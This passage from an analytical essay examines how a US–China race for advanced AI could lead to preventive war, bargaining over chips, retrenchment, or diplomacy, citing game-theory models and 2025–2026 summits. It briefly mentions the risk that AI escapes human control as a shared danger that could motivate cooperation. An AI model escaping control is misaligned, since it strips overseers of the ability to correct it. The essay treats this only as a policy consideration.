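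Powell's analysis suggests that conceding chips gradually is safest. In a model he takes from Fearon, two states bargain over territory that itself adds to military strength. They never fight if each small concession shifts power only slightly, but they may fight if a single concession, such as a mountain pass, shifts it a lot. An AI equivalent would be the shipment of chips that finally allowed the follower's AI to improve itself.

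Sharing could also slow a race. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) models two countries that choose whether to accelerate AGI development at the expense of safety. The country that reaches AGI first receives a larger payoff than the other, which adopts the technology later. Suppose first place is worth 100 points and second place 40, and accelerating raises a country's chance of being first by 20 percentage points. Accelerating then gains it 0.2 × (100 − 40) = 12 points. If sharing raised the value of second place to 80, the gain would fall to 4 points, and a country that put the extra danger at 10 points would no longer accelerate.

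If the challenger holds a convertible and durable lead, Copeland's theory implies that the dominant state may start a war while its forces are still superior. But declining great powers have often retrenched, cutting their spending and foreign commitments to match their reduced strength. In *Graceful Decline?*, Paul MacDonald and Joseph Parent (2011) studied 18 cases since 1870 in which a great power fell in rank, and found retrenchment in at least 11 and perhaps as many as 15.

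Retrenchment worked fairly well, since six of the 15 states later regained their rank. But these declines were mostly gradual. A state that expected to lose its position within two years would have little time to cut commitments or find allies to take them over. A dominant state with nuclear weapons could at least expect to protect its own territory, so containment and retrenchment seem more likely than a major war. The United States would find it hardest to choose between containment and retrenchment over Taiwan, where retrenchment would mean giving up something it has defended for decades.

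#### A convertible but transient lead

The AI leader now faces a decline of its own, because its advantage will soon disappear. It has the preventive motive that Burdette and Demelash associate with a monopoly on AGI. It could also use the lead in bargaining, but the follower can back out of any agreement once it catches up. The leader can therefore keep only gains that don't depend on the follower's goodwill, such as territory or foreign customers who find it expensive to switch.

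The follower does best to wait, provided it is safe in the meantime. That condition matters because, in the worked example, a rival with an 80 percent chance of winning a war would be as frightening if its advantage lasted one year as if it were permanent, provided a war in that year could settle the dispute for good. Secure nuclear forces make such a settlement much harder to impose. That helps to explain why a temporary advantage, like the American nuclear monopoly, need not lead to an attack.

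The leader sacrifices little by sharing in this case because it gives up only what it would lose anyway. For instance, it might accept limits on both sides' military AI while the follower still has reason to want them. A declining dominant state should also hold off, since in Copeland's theory it acts only if it believes its decline is deep and unavoidable. It has another reason to wait if, as Jackson argues, a state can fall behind at first and still pull ahead later.

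#### A narrow lead

A durable but narrow lead might be an advantage in cyber operations, or control of a profitable product that does little for the rest of the economy. The leader gains more by selling such technology than by threatening others with it. The follower can buy substitutes, strengthen its defences or avoid contests in which it is weak. A declining dominant state would retrench where the new capability mattered most. A war over limited stakes remains possible if, for example, the capability determines who controls a stretch of sea.

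A lead that is both narrow and transient gives nobody a good reason to fight. The follower can wait for its own next model, and the leader can sell as much as possible before then. The danger is that governments may misjudge which kind of lead they face, because they have to decide long before the technology has spread and everyone can tell a transient lead from a durable one.

Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, is less optimistic about deals of any kind. In his basic model, cooperation produces the most growth, but the two states sabotage each other because neither can trust the other to hold back. Cooperation becomes possible when he adds the risk that AI escapes control or reaches dangerous users. Shared danger may therefore be a better basis for agreement than a fair division of power.

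### What governments have done so far

The US government acts as if its AI lead matters, but not as if the lead will decide who dominates the world. It restricts chip exports, and its AI action plan of July 2025 stresses national leadership in AI. But it also let Nvidia sell H200 chips to China, which it would hardly have done if it expected computing power to give it lasting dominance within a few years.

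China's behaviour also suggests competition without panic. Its developers publish the weights of some of their best models, which a government would probably not allow if it saw each one as a decisive weapon. According to Mazarr, most reports on official Chinese thinking find no expectation of imminent strategic defeat. Chinese experts see a gradual contest in which using AI widely matters as much as having the best model, which is close to Ding's view of technology and power.

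Armed attacks on data centres have already happened, though not because of a race to AGI. In March 2026, Iran bombed Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain during its conflict with the United States. The bombing shows that AI infrastructure is vulnerable to attack in an ordinary war, but it is not evidence that a state would start a war to stop a rival's AI.

The United States and China have also begun to talk about AI. After a summit in September 2026, the US government announced a regular dialogue and a channel for AI incidents, as Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*. Trump and Xi Jinping discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. Catherine Thorbecke (2026) writes in *The AI arms race has a new front* that Trump spoke of "joint guardrails" without giving details, while China said in its account that AI must always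 remain under human control.

US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two leaders had also agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (Voice of America, 2026) reports that no written statement from the talks included this agreement. An unwritten promise about military software is almost impossible to check, so it does little to solve the commitment problem.

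The talks dealt with dangers both governments share, such as accidents and loss of control. An incident channel could reduce the risk of a preventive attack, because it would let one side explain a suspicious event before the other retaliated. But neither government announced a limit on its computing power or an offer to share its best models, the kind of bargain over the sources of power that Chadefaux describes. The new American restrictions on renting chips to Chinese companies took effect the same month as the Shenzhen meeting. Washington was negotiating with China while trying to slow it down, similar to the strategy in *Hedging for Better Bets*.

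This record is weak evidence about what either government would do in a crisis. Successful covert sabotage would leave few public traces, and a government planning a preventive attack would not announce it. Both governments have also made these choices while the gap between their models was only a few months. If Chinese leaders came to believe the gap was growing and would never close, their past patience would not reliably predict what they did next.
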